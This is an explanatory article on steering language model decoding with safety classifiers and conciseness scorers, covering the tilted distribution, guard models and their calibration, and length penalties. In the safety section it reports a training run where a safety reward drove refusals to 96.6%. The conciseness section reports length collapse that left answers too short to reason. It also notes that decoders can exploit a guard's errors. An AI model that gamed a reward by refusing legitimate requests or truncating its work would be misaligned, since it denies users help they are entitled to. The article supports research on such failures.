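# Safety and conciseness classifiers as reward signals during language model decoding

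## What does it mean to reward a language model while it writes?

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, without retraining it. As the language model (here called the base model) writes, a second program scores the possible continuations, and those with better scores become more likely to end up in the answer. Researchers also call this inference-time alignment, where "inference" means running a finished model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes current techniques as mostly a search for the outputs that score highest on a learned reward.

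The second program can be a large, general model of what people like in an answer, or a smaller and narrower one. A safety classifier, for example, estimates the probability that a text is harmful or breaks a content policy. A conciseness scorer rates how well a text avoids unnecessary words. Both scores are proxies for qualities that people want but can't easily state or check.

### One token after another

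A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The base model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the text written so far (together, the partial answer). The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

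This process of choosing tokens is called decoding. Even when nobody is steering the model, the software can choose in different ways. It can always take the most probable token, draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or draw only from the ten most probable tokens. The probabilities reflect the text the base model learned from, so likely text may be unwelcome. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) notes that a model that faithfully imitates pages collected from the web also reproduces their toxicity and misinformation.

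### Learning a score from comparisons

A decoder needs a score for each continuation so that it can favour the better ones. In most cases, developers can't write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such choices by showing annotators prompts with two answers each, then train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores.

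The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token and outputs a single number. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A reward of 3.2 on its own therefore doesn't show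 whether an answer is good.

The score remains a proxy however carefully developers train it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects agreement rates from three earlier projects: annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one and 72% in another, and with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. With that much disagreement, it is doubtful that a single true score exists. A "preferred" answer is also only the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong. Lambert notes that raters often like longer answers, which can seem more thorough to someone reading quickly, so models trained on their choices tend to be wordy. This observation comes from training rather than decoding, but both use the same kind of reward model. Selecting too hard for such a flawed score eventually makes answers worse, which is called over-optimisation.

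### Reward minus a penalty

Making the expected score as high as possible fails even if the score measures exactly what we want. Korbak and colleagues show that the distribution with the highest expected score puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Researchers have seen this collapse when training models for translation, summarisation and dialogue, with text becoming repetitive, less fluent and less varied.

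Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping a distribution over outputs because the spread of probabilities carries information about the model's uncertainty, and because the single most likely output is often poor. They concede that there is a case for seeking only the best answer, since a person who asks a question wants that and has no use for a distribution. This case looks even weaker when the score is a proxy, because one would expect to find texts that the scorer has overrated at the very top of the ranking.

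The standard remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the base model. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(steered distribution, base distribution).

The second quantity is the KL divergence, which measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the base model's. It is the average, over answers from the steered distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the steered probability to the base probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when steering puts a lot of probability on text that the base model would almost never write. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, and it keeps the text close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

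This objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

tilted probability = base probability × exp(w × score) / Z,

where the weight w equals 1/β, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short enough to sketch, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent version. Rewrite the objective in terms of the tilted distribution, and it becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the steered distribution and the tilted one. The first term does not depend on the steering at all. The second costs nothing only when the two distributions coincide, so the tilt is the unique best choice.

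Suppose someone asks how to remove a red wine stain, and the base model gives three possible first tokens. A conciseness scorer rates the token that starts a polite opening lowest and the one that starts a direct instruction highest.

| First token | Base probability | Score | Base × exp(score) | Tilted, w = 1 | Tilted, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
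| "To" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| "Blot" | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With a weight of 1, "Blot" goes from the least likely token to the most likely, but "Certainly" still appears almost one time in five. Doubling the weight nearly eliminates it, while a weight of zero would give the base model. The tilt scores highest under the penalised objective with β = 1. The base model has an expected score of 0.70 and no penalty. Always writing "Blot" scores 2 but has a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The tilt has an expected score of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net score of 1.03.

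The example treats a first token as if it were a complete answer. The theorem applies to any set of options, but the options people care about are whole answers, so Z is a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation. Many decoding methods therefore apply the tilt at each token instead, where the sum runs only over the vocabulary. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to add w times the score of the extended partial answer to the log-probability of each candidate token, then renormalise. This requires the scorer to rate unfinished text, and the result matches the ideal tilt over whole answers only if those ratings accurately account for how the answer will continue.

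Retraining and decoding can thus have the same target. According to Korbak and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adjusts a model's weights until its output approximates the tilted distribution, while decoding methods are meant to sample from that distribution directly, without changing the weights. The results can be bad because the score doesn't capture what people want, which makes the target itself bad, or because the sampling misses a good target.

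### Best-of-N

The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N answers from the base model, scores each one only once it is complete, and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no access to the token probabilities, only the ability to ask for several answers. Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on each query.

Raising N strengthens selection in roughly the same way as raising the weight in the tilt, but the model has to write N complete answers. If the three options in the table were complete answers, Best-of-4 would return the top-scoring one about 59% of the time, the middle one 35% and the lowest 6%, which is fairly close to the tilt with a weight of 1. Best-of-N can only return one of the N answers that the base model produced. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* treats this dependence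 on the base model's candidates as a fundamental limit of sampling-based methods.

### From attribute classifiers to reward models

Token-by-token steering started with classifiers for single attributes such as topic, sentiment or toxicity, and reward models came later. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) attached tiny classifiers to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At each token, PPLM nudged the base model's internal state to make the attribute more likely, with a KL term to keep the text fluent. The method worked, but it was slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token on a larger GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering. Their own method, GeDi, took about 0.1 seconds. It used a smaller language model to predict the next token twice, once as if the text were of the wanted kind and once as if it were of the unwanted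 kind. The ratio between the two predictions gave a score for every token in the vocabulary at once. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would have the attribute. It multiplied the classifier's output into the base model's probabilities for the 200 most likely tokens and renormalised, which is the tilt with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the score and a weight of 1. From 2023 on, a series of methods replaced the attribute classifier with reward models and value functions (estimates of the score an answer will end up with), as described in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

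### Several narrow scorers or one general one?

Narrow scorers for safety and brevity are useful mainly because requirements change, although a general reward model could in principle cover both. Peysakhovich and Berman observe in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) that the right trade-off between helpfulness and safety can differ from one use to another and can shift as policies evolve. For example, a homework helper for children should handle a question about drug doses differently from a reference tool for nurses. If the trade-off is built into the language model's weights, every revision requires another training run.

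With separate scorers, developers can adjust the trade-off between goals. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) uses interchangeable scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and changing the balance between them takes 0.05 milliseconds and no training. The scorers can also be very small. The learned classifiers in PPLM had roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the language model they steered. Developers can replace one scorer without changing the others, and Yang and Klein note that they can even replace the base model, provided the new one divides text into the same tokens. When a bad answer gets through, an operator can check whether the safety scorer missed the problem or its score was outweighed by another, which a single combined reward would not show.

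Some of these advantages need qualifying. The base model needs no retraining, but the scorers sometimes do. Peysakhovich and Berman point out that when a scorer for partial answers has learned to predict one combined reward, a new reward requires a new scorer. A company that changes its definition of prohibited content will probably have to update its safety classifier, although that is a much smaller job than retraining the language model. People can also read each score separately and still not understand why the scorer gave it. Xie and colleagues list limited transparency among the weaknesses of reward-guided decoding in general, along with sensitivity to adversarial inputs and the computation needed to run the scorers at every step.

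The more serious objection is that each narrow scorer covers only one aspect of what people want. An empty response is safe and as short as possible, and a one-line refusal does nearly as well on both counts. If safety and conciseness are the only scores, only the base model's own probabilities favor a useful answer, and their influence shrinks as the weights on the scores increase. Adding a helpfulness score counteracts this, but then someone has to decide how much safety to trade for helpfulness, when the two scores may not be on comparable scales. A general reward model learns a rough version of this trade-off from its training data, because the annotators weighed usefulness, safety and length against one another each time they picked an answer.

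## How does a safety classifier become a reward?

Before training a safety classifier, its developers write a policy that lists the kinds of content they consider harmful and defines where each one starts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the policy behind Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models (language models fine-tuned to judge whether prompts and answers are safe) from Alibaba's Qwen team. The policy has nine categories, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation. One category, for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), applies only to prompts. Most guards return either "safe" or "unsafe", but Qwen3Guard can also return "controversial", for content that is harmful only in some settings or under some policies.

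The team then collected over 1.19 million prompts and answers, both human-annotated and synthetic. It paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Chat models seldom write unsafe answers, so the team generated those with models that had not yet had safety training. Several larger Qwen models voted on a label for each unlabelled example, and their votes had an F1 score above 0.9 when compared with a small set of human labels. F1, which has a maximum of 1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are unsafe and the share of unsafe texts that are flagged.

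The mix of training examples affects how strict the classifier is. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model passed borderline texts it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to find its controversial cases. It trained two models on different mixes and looked for texts they classified differently. A guard's "probability of harm" therefore depends partly on proportions its developers chose, which may be very different from those in real conversations.

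### From toxicity scores to probes

The smallest scorers are toxicity classifiers. In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) steers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Detoxify, which returns six scores between 0 and 1 in a single pass: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, obscenity and threat. At each step, Detoxify rates the 20 most likely next tokens in context, and the decoder lowers the log-probability of the toxic ones. This takes little compute, but toxicity classifiers target abusive language, so they may well pass polite instructions for making a weapon.

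Guard models cover more kinds of harm. The best known are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. They typically read the conversation and predict a single verdict word. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that this encourages shortcuts, because a model can get the verdict right by spotting a few suspicious words. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in an answer and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the answer is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then picks the label that makes the hidden words easier to predict. GeDi's score, from the previous section, relies on a similar comparison. When the researchers had the same trained model predict the verdict directly, its average F1 over five test sets fell from 0.86 to 0.79. At its default settings, the method needs six fill-in passes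 per text, so a decoder that scores 20 candidates per token would need 120 passes for each token.

Other guards classify text token by token while the base model is still writing. One is Stream, a version of Qwen3Guard with a small classification layer that labels every new token. To train it, the team had to find where each unsafe answer became unsafe. They cut answers off after each token, had several language models continue them, and looked for the first cut after which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe. A large model also had to classify the text up to that point as unsafe. Stream's F1 score is about two points lower than that of the version that reads whole answers. Developers also need a rule for combining the token labels into one verdict. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if a guard flags any token, while Qwen3Guard requires two flagged tokens in a row to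 avoid false alarms.

A probe is a small classifier that needs no separate language model because it reads the base model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the base model already computes for each token. The probe in *PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, combines hidden states from several layers and outputs a probability for each category of harm at each position. Training changes only the probe. On a 122-billion-parameter model, it added between 0.8% and 2.3% to the running time. The simplest variant uses each position by itself, and the others also keep a running summary of what came before. With a 9-billion-parameter base model, the better of two summary designs raised average F1 on answers from eight test sets from 0.80 to 0.86, close to the full Qwen3Guard's 0.87. However, *PGuard* tests its probe as a monitor and doesn't change the base model's token probabilities. To steer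 with the probe, a decoder would first have to run the base model on each candidate token, because a token's hidden state doesn't exist until the model has processed it.

Unlike these scorers, which learn from labels on single texts, cost models learn from comparisons, like the reward models in the previous section. The best-known example comes from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* explains that Safe RLHF uses two sets of preference labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness, and trains a separate model on each. A higher cost means a more harmful answer, so a decoder subtracts the cost when it scores an answer. Comparisons can show that one bomb recipe is more harmful than another, which a yes-or-no label can't. But as with reward scores, only the differences between costs are meaningful, so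 someone has to decide separately how low the cost must be for an answer to be acceptable.

### Turning a verdict into a number

A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" also assigns a probability to each word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to recover it. The guard produces a raw score z (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. Keep only the two label tokens and renormalise:

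P(safe) = exp(z_safe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

The developer can use this probability, P, as the score, or use its logarithm or its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). For a guard with two labels, the log-odds equal z_safe − z_unsafe. The developer can also choose a threshold and record only whether the text passes.

| P(safe) | Log-probability | Log-odds | Passes at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.20 | no |
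| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | no |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 | no |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 | yes |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 | yes |

These choices lead to very different behaviour once the score goes into the tilt. Suppose two candidate tokens are equally likely under the base model, and the classifier gives one a 0.90 chance of being safe and the other 0.99. The gap is 0.09 in probability and about 2.4 in log-odds. With a weight of 1, a decoder that uses the probability favours the safer token by a factor of 1.09, while one that uses log-odds favours it by a factor of 11. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another factor of 10 with log-odds and almost nothing with probability. A decoder that uses log-odds therefore keeps favouring tokens for tiny gains in the classifier's probability, even over tokens that the base model rates as more likely.

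The log-probability of safety, which FUDGE uses, differs a lot between bad candidates (going from 0.01 to 0.10 is a tenfold increase in probability) but hardly at all between good ones. It suits a developer who mostly wants to avoid clear harm and doesn't care whether an acceptable answer has a 95% or 99% probability of being safe.

Raising the weight on the probability cannot make it behave like the log-odds, because the log-odds is a nonlinear function of the probability. With a weight of about 27, the step from 0.90 to 0.99 gets a factor of 11, the same as log-odds at a weight of 1. But the step from 0.50 to 0.90 then gets a factor of more than 40,000, compared with 9 for log-odds.

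A pass/fail score records only whether a classifier's output clears a threshold. Decoders usually use it as a filter. For example, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) allows only tokens whose predicted safety clears a cutoff.

The choice between probability and log-odds matters more because guards tend to give extreme probabilities. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) tested Llama Guard 2 on answers from four language models. Before any further training, the guard's probability of harm was below 0.1 or above 0.9 for 80 to 93% of answers to jailbreak prompts and for 99 or 100% of answers to benign ones. Most candidates will therefore get almost the same score on the probability scale. Log-odds will separate them, but only by relying on differences such as 0.990 versus 0.999, and guards are probably not accurate to the third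 decimal place. A developer could cap the log-odds at 4.6 so that probabilities above 0.99 earn no extra reward.

Ball and Haupt convert the score differently. In a training experiment, they reward a language model for the distance between Llama Guard's probability and 0.5, so this term rewards clearly unsafe answers as much as clearly safe ones. That makes sense only because a filter later removes the clearly unsafe answers. A decoder that used this reward without a filter would encourage harmful answers.

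### Accuracy and calibration

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on the same test sets, and the table shows seven of those guards. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and BeaverTails, from a 2023 dataset of human preferences about safety, contains prompts with answers. The average F1 covers these two sets and OpenAI Moderation, XSTest, XSTest-Response and SafeRLHF. The last column is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. It covers the same six sets plus PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

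| Guard | F1, ToxicChat | F1, BeaverTails | Average F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 8.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 12.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 11.9% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 16.1% |

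Size doesn't guarantee accuracy. But F1 depends on the cutoff, here 0.5, and a decoder may not use one. The smallest ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, has an F1 of only 0.26 on SafeRLHF, but it scores 0.91 for ranking on the same data, where precision is averaged over all possible cutoffs. It puts the answers in roughly the right order, but 0.5 is the wrong cutoff for it. This would ruin a pass/fail score at 0.5 but would affect a tilt based on log-odds much less, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score changes nothing after renormalising.

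Scores from different papers are harder to compare, even when the test set has the same name. WildGuard's F1 on SafeRLHF is 0.64 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and 0.92 in results from Lek and colleagues, who kept only prompts that came with both a safe and an unsafe answer. This filtering probably explains much of the difference.

Calibration matters most for scores that stretch the top of the scale, such as log-odds. If a guard reports 0.99 for texts that are safe only 90% of the time, their log-odds are too high by 2.4, and the decoder applies an unwarranted factor of 11. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found that each had an average calibration error above 10%. Llama Guard and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The table above suggests only modest progress since then, with Qwen3Guard's error reaching 27% on the OpenAI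 Moderation set. Even an accurate guard can be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.93 for WildGuard and a calibration error of 35%.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant that developers choose on held-out data. Liu and colleagues found that it helped with judging answers. For a two-label guard, it divides the log-odds by the same constant, so in a decoder that already uses log-odds, it has the same effect as lowering the weight on the guard's score. It can correct general overconfidence, but it can't change which of two candidates gets the higher score from the guard.

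The guard also has to work on the base model's own writing. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 0.60 on answers by Llama 2 to 0.91 on answers by Starling. F1 tends to drop when unsafe texts are rare, so part of this gap may reflect how often each model's answers were unsafe. Still, a developer would be wise to test a guard on the model it will steer. Even then, the developer can't tell from an average over ordinary answers how many of the guard's mistakes a decoder will find when it searches for high scores. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this problem.

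### Whose idea of safe?

These accuracy figures measure agreement with labels that follow a particular policy, which other people may not share. Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", shows how much the policy matters. If the 8-billion-parameter version treats controversial prompts as unsafe, its F1 is 0.91 on a test set called Aegis and 0.69 on OpenAI Moderation. If it treats them as safe, the figures become 0.76 and 0.81. The guard and the prompts are the same in both cases, but the two test sets have different standards for what counts as unsafe.

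People labelling the same answers disagree too. To test how early Stream catches harm, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence in each answer, because agreement on the exact token is low. The team still had to discard answers on which the annotators differed. Automated judges also disagree. On one set of mostly harmful prompts, the team found that WildGuard rated 64.7% of a model's answers safe, while a large general-purpose Qwen model rated 47.5% safe.

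Some of this is probably because guards have different policies. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on, and passed the answers to three guards. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard's categories include privacy and misinformation, and Llama Guard 3 uses a third list of categories. The researchers expected frequent disagreement and counted an answer as unsafe only if at least two of the three guards flagged it. A decoder steered by one guard may therefore look noticeably less safe when another grades it.

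An answer can be harmful after one question and harmless after another, so a guard needs the prompt as input, but the prompt can also affect its score too much. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard, although the answers were still safe. It didn't rise for ShieldGemma, which the researchers attribute to its separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. This sensitivity to the prompt would be a serious problem for a fixed threshold, because a careful answer to an alarming question could fail whatever its content. It would affect a tilt less if the prompt lowered every candidate's log-odds by a similar amount.

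The right threshold depends on the reader as well as the prompt. Coroi gives the example of a doctor, who is comfortable with graphic language about a medical condition, and a patient with that condition, who may not be. Many systems already allow some adjustment. *PGuard*, for example, has a separate threshold for each category of harm, with different values for prompts and answers. Coroi goes further and sets thresholds for each user, using PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated AI answers. A user's threshold in each category is the median Detoxify score of the answers that the user accepted.

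Coroi compares this threshold method with a simpler one that penalises every candidate in proportion to its toxicity. The threshold method penalises only scores above the threshold, by the squared difference between the logarithms of the score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a score of 0.02 gives a penalty of about 0.5 and a score of 0.10 a penalty of about 5.3, before weighting. Error was measured as the difference in toxicity between each answer and the one the user had originally accepted, as scored by a second classifier, Google's Perspective API. Over all prompts, the simple method reduced this error by 21% and the threshold method by 15%. On the prompts where each method could change anything, the simple method reduced it by 23% and the threshold method by 34%, although the second figure comes from only 78 prompts.

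This is encouraging for thresholds, but it doesn't show whether the logarithm, the squaring or the threshold itself made the difference. The user profiles are also unreliable. PRISM's participants mostly rated how helpful the answers were, and someone may accept a rude answer because it is correct. Coroi's simple method treats a high toxicity weight in a user's profile as dislike and steers harder, but another of her methods treats a high average weight as tolerance and turns steering off, because users with high weights had often just seen more toxic text. Detoxify adds errors too, since toxicity classifiers can give high scores to harmless mentions of identity. The model could therefore avoid the subject when users write about their own religion or sexuality.

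The most important quality a safety reward omits is usefulness. Guards generally count a refusal as safe, and under most policies it is, so refusing can be the easiest way to earn the reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows this in a training run rather than a decoding experiment. A 4-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 whenever Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. On WildJailbreak test prompts, with the model's reasoning mode switched off, WildGuard rated 65% of its answers safe before training and 100% afterwards, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Qwen3Guard also labels whether an answer is a refusal. When the reward used this label to penalise refusals and included a helpfulness score, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while WildGuard still rated 98% of answers safe.

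## How is conciseness scored, and what happens when the score is pushed too far?

*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer as concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy. A 400-word answer can meet this standard even when a ten-word answer doesn't. A short answer can also leave out information the reader needs. For example, "Blot it" is shorter than a two-sentence method for removing a red wine stain, but it leaves out what to blot with and what to do next.

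The standard for conciseness also depends on the reader. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, point out that regulatory disclosures and extra explanation in a lesson can look redundant but still be essential. Length is much easier to measure than waste, because the decoding software only has to count tokens, so developers often use it as a proxy.

### Counting tokens

The simplest length penalty takes a fixed amount off the reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use

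adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens longer than another loses 2.7 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 2.7 points separate two answers when annotators would pick the better one 94% of the time. One or two extra sentences can therefore cancel out a large difference in quality.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows that if a model's accuracy rises with the length of its reasoning and eventually levels off, any fixed penalty per token favours stopping before it levels off. The score "accuracy − λ × length" is highest where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy, and once accuracy has levelled off, another token adds nothing. Stopping early is reasonable if λ reflects the money or reader's time that each token takes. But accuracy levels off later on hard questions than on easy ones, so a penalty that trims padding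 from an easy answer may remove reasoning that a hard one needs.

Developers have found several ways to soften the length penalty. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a penalty that applies only near the maximum length. If the maximum were 16,000 tokens and the penalty started above 12,000, an answer of 14,000 tokens would lose 0.05 and one of 16,000 or more would lose 0.1. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reward brevity only in correct answers to problems that the model usually solves. They compare the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to the same problem. In training, this cut the average length by 25.8% with little loss of accuracy. When they also halved the maximum length during training, from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy finished two points below its starting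 level.

### Scoring waste instead of length

A language model can also judge waste directly, using a rubric. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a judge with 31 billion parameters, which gives each solution a penalty of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 for each of four qualities: valid reasoning, verification, clarity and efficiency. Efficiency means avoiding unnecessary dead ends, while a separate conciseness score depends on the token count. A long solution with no dead ends could therefore get no efficiency penalty but a low conciseness score.

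However, asking a language model to rate conciseness can fail. Ghafari and colleagues asked a GPT model to rate answers from 0 to 10, and its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with people's, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they gave it two answers and asked which was more concise, its choice matched people's only 39% of the time.

Their own metric, ConCISE, has a language model shorten the answer and measures how much it could remove. The model writes three shorter versions: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant original sentences, and a copy of the answer without its non-essential words. A second prompt asks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places. The score is the average of the three lengths, each divided by the length of the original. If a 100-word answer shrinks to 40, 60 and 50 words, it scores 0.5, and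 an answer that can't shrink at all scores 1. (The paper's definitions of its symbols would turn this scale upside down, but the formula itself and the positive correlation with human ratings both fit the version given here.)

Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, together with padded versions written by GPT-4o. Three people rated the answers and compared them in pairs. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the human ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, and ConCISE matched the human choice in 90 to 94% of pairs, depending on which language model did the shortening. These figures are much better than those for the plain ratings, but the test was easy because the padded answers were deliberately made much longer. A word count would probably have picked the right answer in nearly every pair, and the researchers didn't include one for comparison.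 It is unclear whether ConCISE can distinguish a compact answer from an incomplete one of the same length. ConCISE is also too slow to run on every candidate token, because each score requires a language model to write three new texts.

### Why not leave length to the reward model?

A general reward model learns from people's choices, and people seem to like length more than some automated judges do. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings with those of six language models on two datasets. All six models gave longer answers lower scores than people did on both datasets, after adjustment for other differences such as tone and formatting. These associations don't show that people like padding, since longer answers may contain more of what people want. The paper found no reliable gap for technical questions, although that sample was smaller.

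Reward models vary more in how they treat length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each problem was paired with a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. A language model then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, which suggests that it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers from the training data and had apparently overcorrected.

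On more ordinary text, longer answers still tend to receive slightly higher rewards. *PIKA* (2025) analyses 5,000 prompts with five answers each and finds a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The longest answer received the highest reward for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

As with any narrow scorer, an operator can adjust the weight on a separate conciseness score. This is a better argument for a separate scorer than the usual one, that general reward models favour long answers, because only some of them do. If a developer adds a length penalty to a reward model that already marks down long answers, the decoder will penalise length twice.

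### Length collapse and training collapse

The most detailed study of a trained conciseness scorer is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*. They started with a public set of maths problems and solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One large Qwen model wrote a more concise and a more redundant version of each solution. Another scored these versions from 0.1 to 1, based on repetition, irrelevant steps and token count. They kept only the concise versions with high scores and the redundant versions with low ones. This left 65,878 examples, which they used to train and validate a 3-billion-parameter model that predicts the score from a problem and its solution.

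The labels came entirely from a language model, because human ratings are expensive and inconsistent. The labelling prompt counts "additional confirmation or verification" as repetition, so a solution loses points for including a check of its result, even though checking catches errors. The rubric in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* instead rewards verification. Because the ambiguous cases were discarded, the scorer learned mostly from obvious differences, but a decoder often has to choose between nearly equal candidates.

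Wang and colleagues built the scorer because rewards based on token counts kept failing in reinforcement learning, in two ways. In "length collapse", the reward keeps rising while the answers shrink drastically. One model trained with such a reward responded to an inequality with only the final answer, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. The answer was correct, but the researchers believe the model had memorised it. In "training collapse", the reward falls along with the length. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the developers of a model called Light-R1 had already limited their reward for short answers to prevent length collapse.

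The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for two base models. All the results come from training, in which the rewards changed the models' weights. The cosine reward varies with length along a cosine curve, with separate settings for right and wrong answers. The Kimi reward comes from the Kimi 1.5 model and ranks each answer by length against other answers to the same problem.

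| Reward during training | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.2% | 535.5 | 28.8% | 598.6 |
| Plus cosine length reward | 63.4% | 291.4 | 10.0% | 10.5 |
| Plus Kimi length reward | 66.4% | 302.1 | 21.4% | 97.0 |
| Gated conciseness score | 76.0% | 398.2 | 29.6% | 340.1 |

With the cosine reward, Qwen's answers became 46% shorter and its accuracy fell by almost 15 points. Llama's answers shrank to about ten tokens, too few to show any reasoning. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama still scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a collapsed model look only somewhat weaker than before.

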